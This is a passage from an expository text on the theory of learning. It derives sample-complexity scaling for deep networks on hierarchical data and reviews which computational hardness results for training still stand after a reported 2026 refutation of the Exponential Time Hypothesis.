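training strings, which is polynomial in $d$. Shallow networks, tested on small versions, needed a number proportional to the number of all possible strings, $C\,p^{d-1}$. For $C=p=8$, the counts are:

| Symbols $d$ | Levels $L$ | Deep network | All possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 4,096 | 17 million |
| 128 | 7 | 17 million | $4\times10^{115}$ |

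The formula gives the point where a network can detect that two pairs of symbols are interchangeable. Pairs that come from the same parent symbol have the same correlation with the class, so a network can use these correlations to group the pairs and treat each group as one symbol. The remaining task then has one fewer level.

To see where $C\,p^L$ comes from, let $v$ be the number of symbols at each level. Because the rules are random, some symbols occur slightly more often than others in each class. The squared relative size of this difference is about $v/p$ one level down, and every further level divides it by $p$, so it is $v/p^{L-1}$ for the parents of the final pairs. There are $vp$ possible pairs at each position, so each one occurs with a given class in about $n/(Cvp)$ strings, and the squared relative noise in that count is $Cvp/n$. This noise equals the signal, $v/p^{L-1}$, when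 $n=C\,p^L$.

The argument is heuristic, but the experiments agree with it. It also shows that hierarchy makes a task learnable by gradient descent only if the parts correlate with the output. A hierarchy can lack these correlations. Suppose 0 expands into 00 or 11, and 1 into 01 or 10. The class is then the parity of the whole string. The hierarchy has the same shape as before, so the formula predicts learning from $2d$ strings, but no group of fewer than $d$ positions carries any information about the class. Natural text has measurable correlations between distant words, which is some evidence that language is closer to the random rules than to parity.

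### Which hardness results still stand

Some of these limits do not depend on unproved assumptions. The bounds for kernels, online SGD and infinitely wide shallow networks are theorems about particular methods, and the bound for parities covers every method that relies on inexact averages.

Proving limits on all efficient algorithms does require assumptions. If 10% of a parity's outputs are wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and cryptographers assume that no other polynomial-time algorithm can learn the parity. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021) proved a similar limit for a single-index model, the function $\cos(2\pi\gamma\,u\cdot x)$ with $\gamma$ of order $\sqrt d$ and a little noise. Learning it efficiently would give a fast quantum algorithm for problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimension) on which modern cryptography relies. The information exponent of this function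 is only 2, but the corresponding coefficient is exponentially small in $d$, so the curse appears in the constant factor instead of the exponent.

In October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a widely used assumption, turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. The ETH said that, for some $c>0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. Both results have computer-checked proofs.

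The refutation of ETH affects a theorem on the curse of dimensionality in training. Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier showed in 2022 that, if ETH holds, fitting a shallow ReLU network to $n$ points in $d$ dimensions takes about as long as brute-force search, whose time grows roughly like $n^d$. Because ETH is false, the theorem no longer supports that conclusion. Some of Goel and colleagues' bounds on training time also lose their support, because they assume a stronger version of ETH, which must be false too.

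| Hardness result | Assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the best neuron to add | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Learning pseudorandom functions | one-way functions exist | stands |
| Learning parities from noisy outputs | noisy parities are hard | stands |
| Learning a rapidly oscillating cosine with noise | lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers | stands |
| Fitting shallow networks no faster than about $n^d$ | ETH | no longer supported |

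"Stands" means that the refutation does not affect the assumption. All four assumptions remain unproved. They rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and the new algorithm for 3-SAT is far from polynomial. The refutation also does not affect the cryptographic hardness result for data on a tightly folded curve. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, add that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. They also report that P versus NP was still open in November.

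Another result from that October was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns approximation problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) lists the proof among OpenAI's manuscripts. Hardness theorems that had assumed the conjecture now need only P ≠ NP.

Fitting a shallow network may still take as long as Froese and colleagues concluded, because refuting an assumption does not make the results that relied on it false. They also proved a weaker bound under a different assumption from complexity theory, FPT ≠ W[1], which the refutation of ETH does not contradict. This bound rules out any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of $n$ times a factor depending only on $d$, so the power of $n$ must still grow with the dimension. The new algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best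 bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large.
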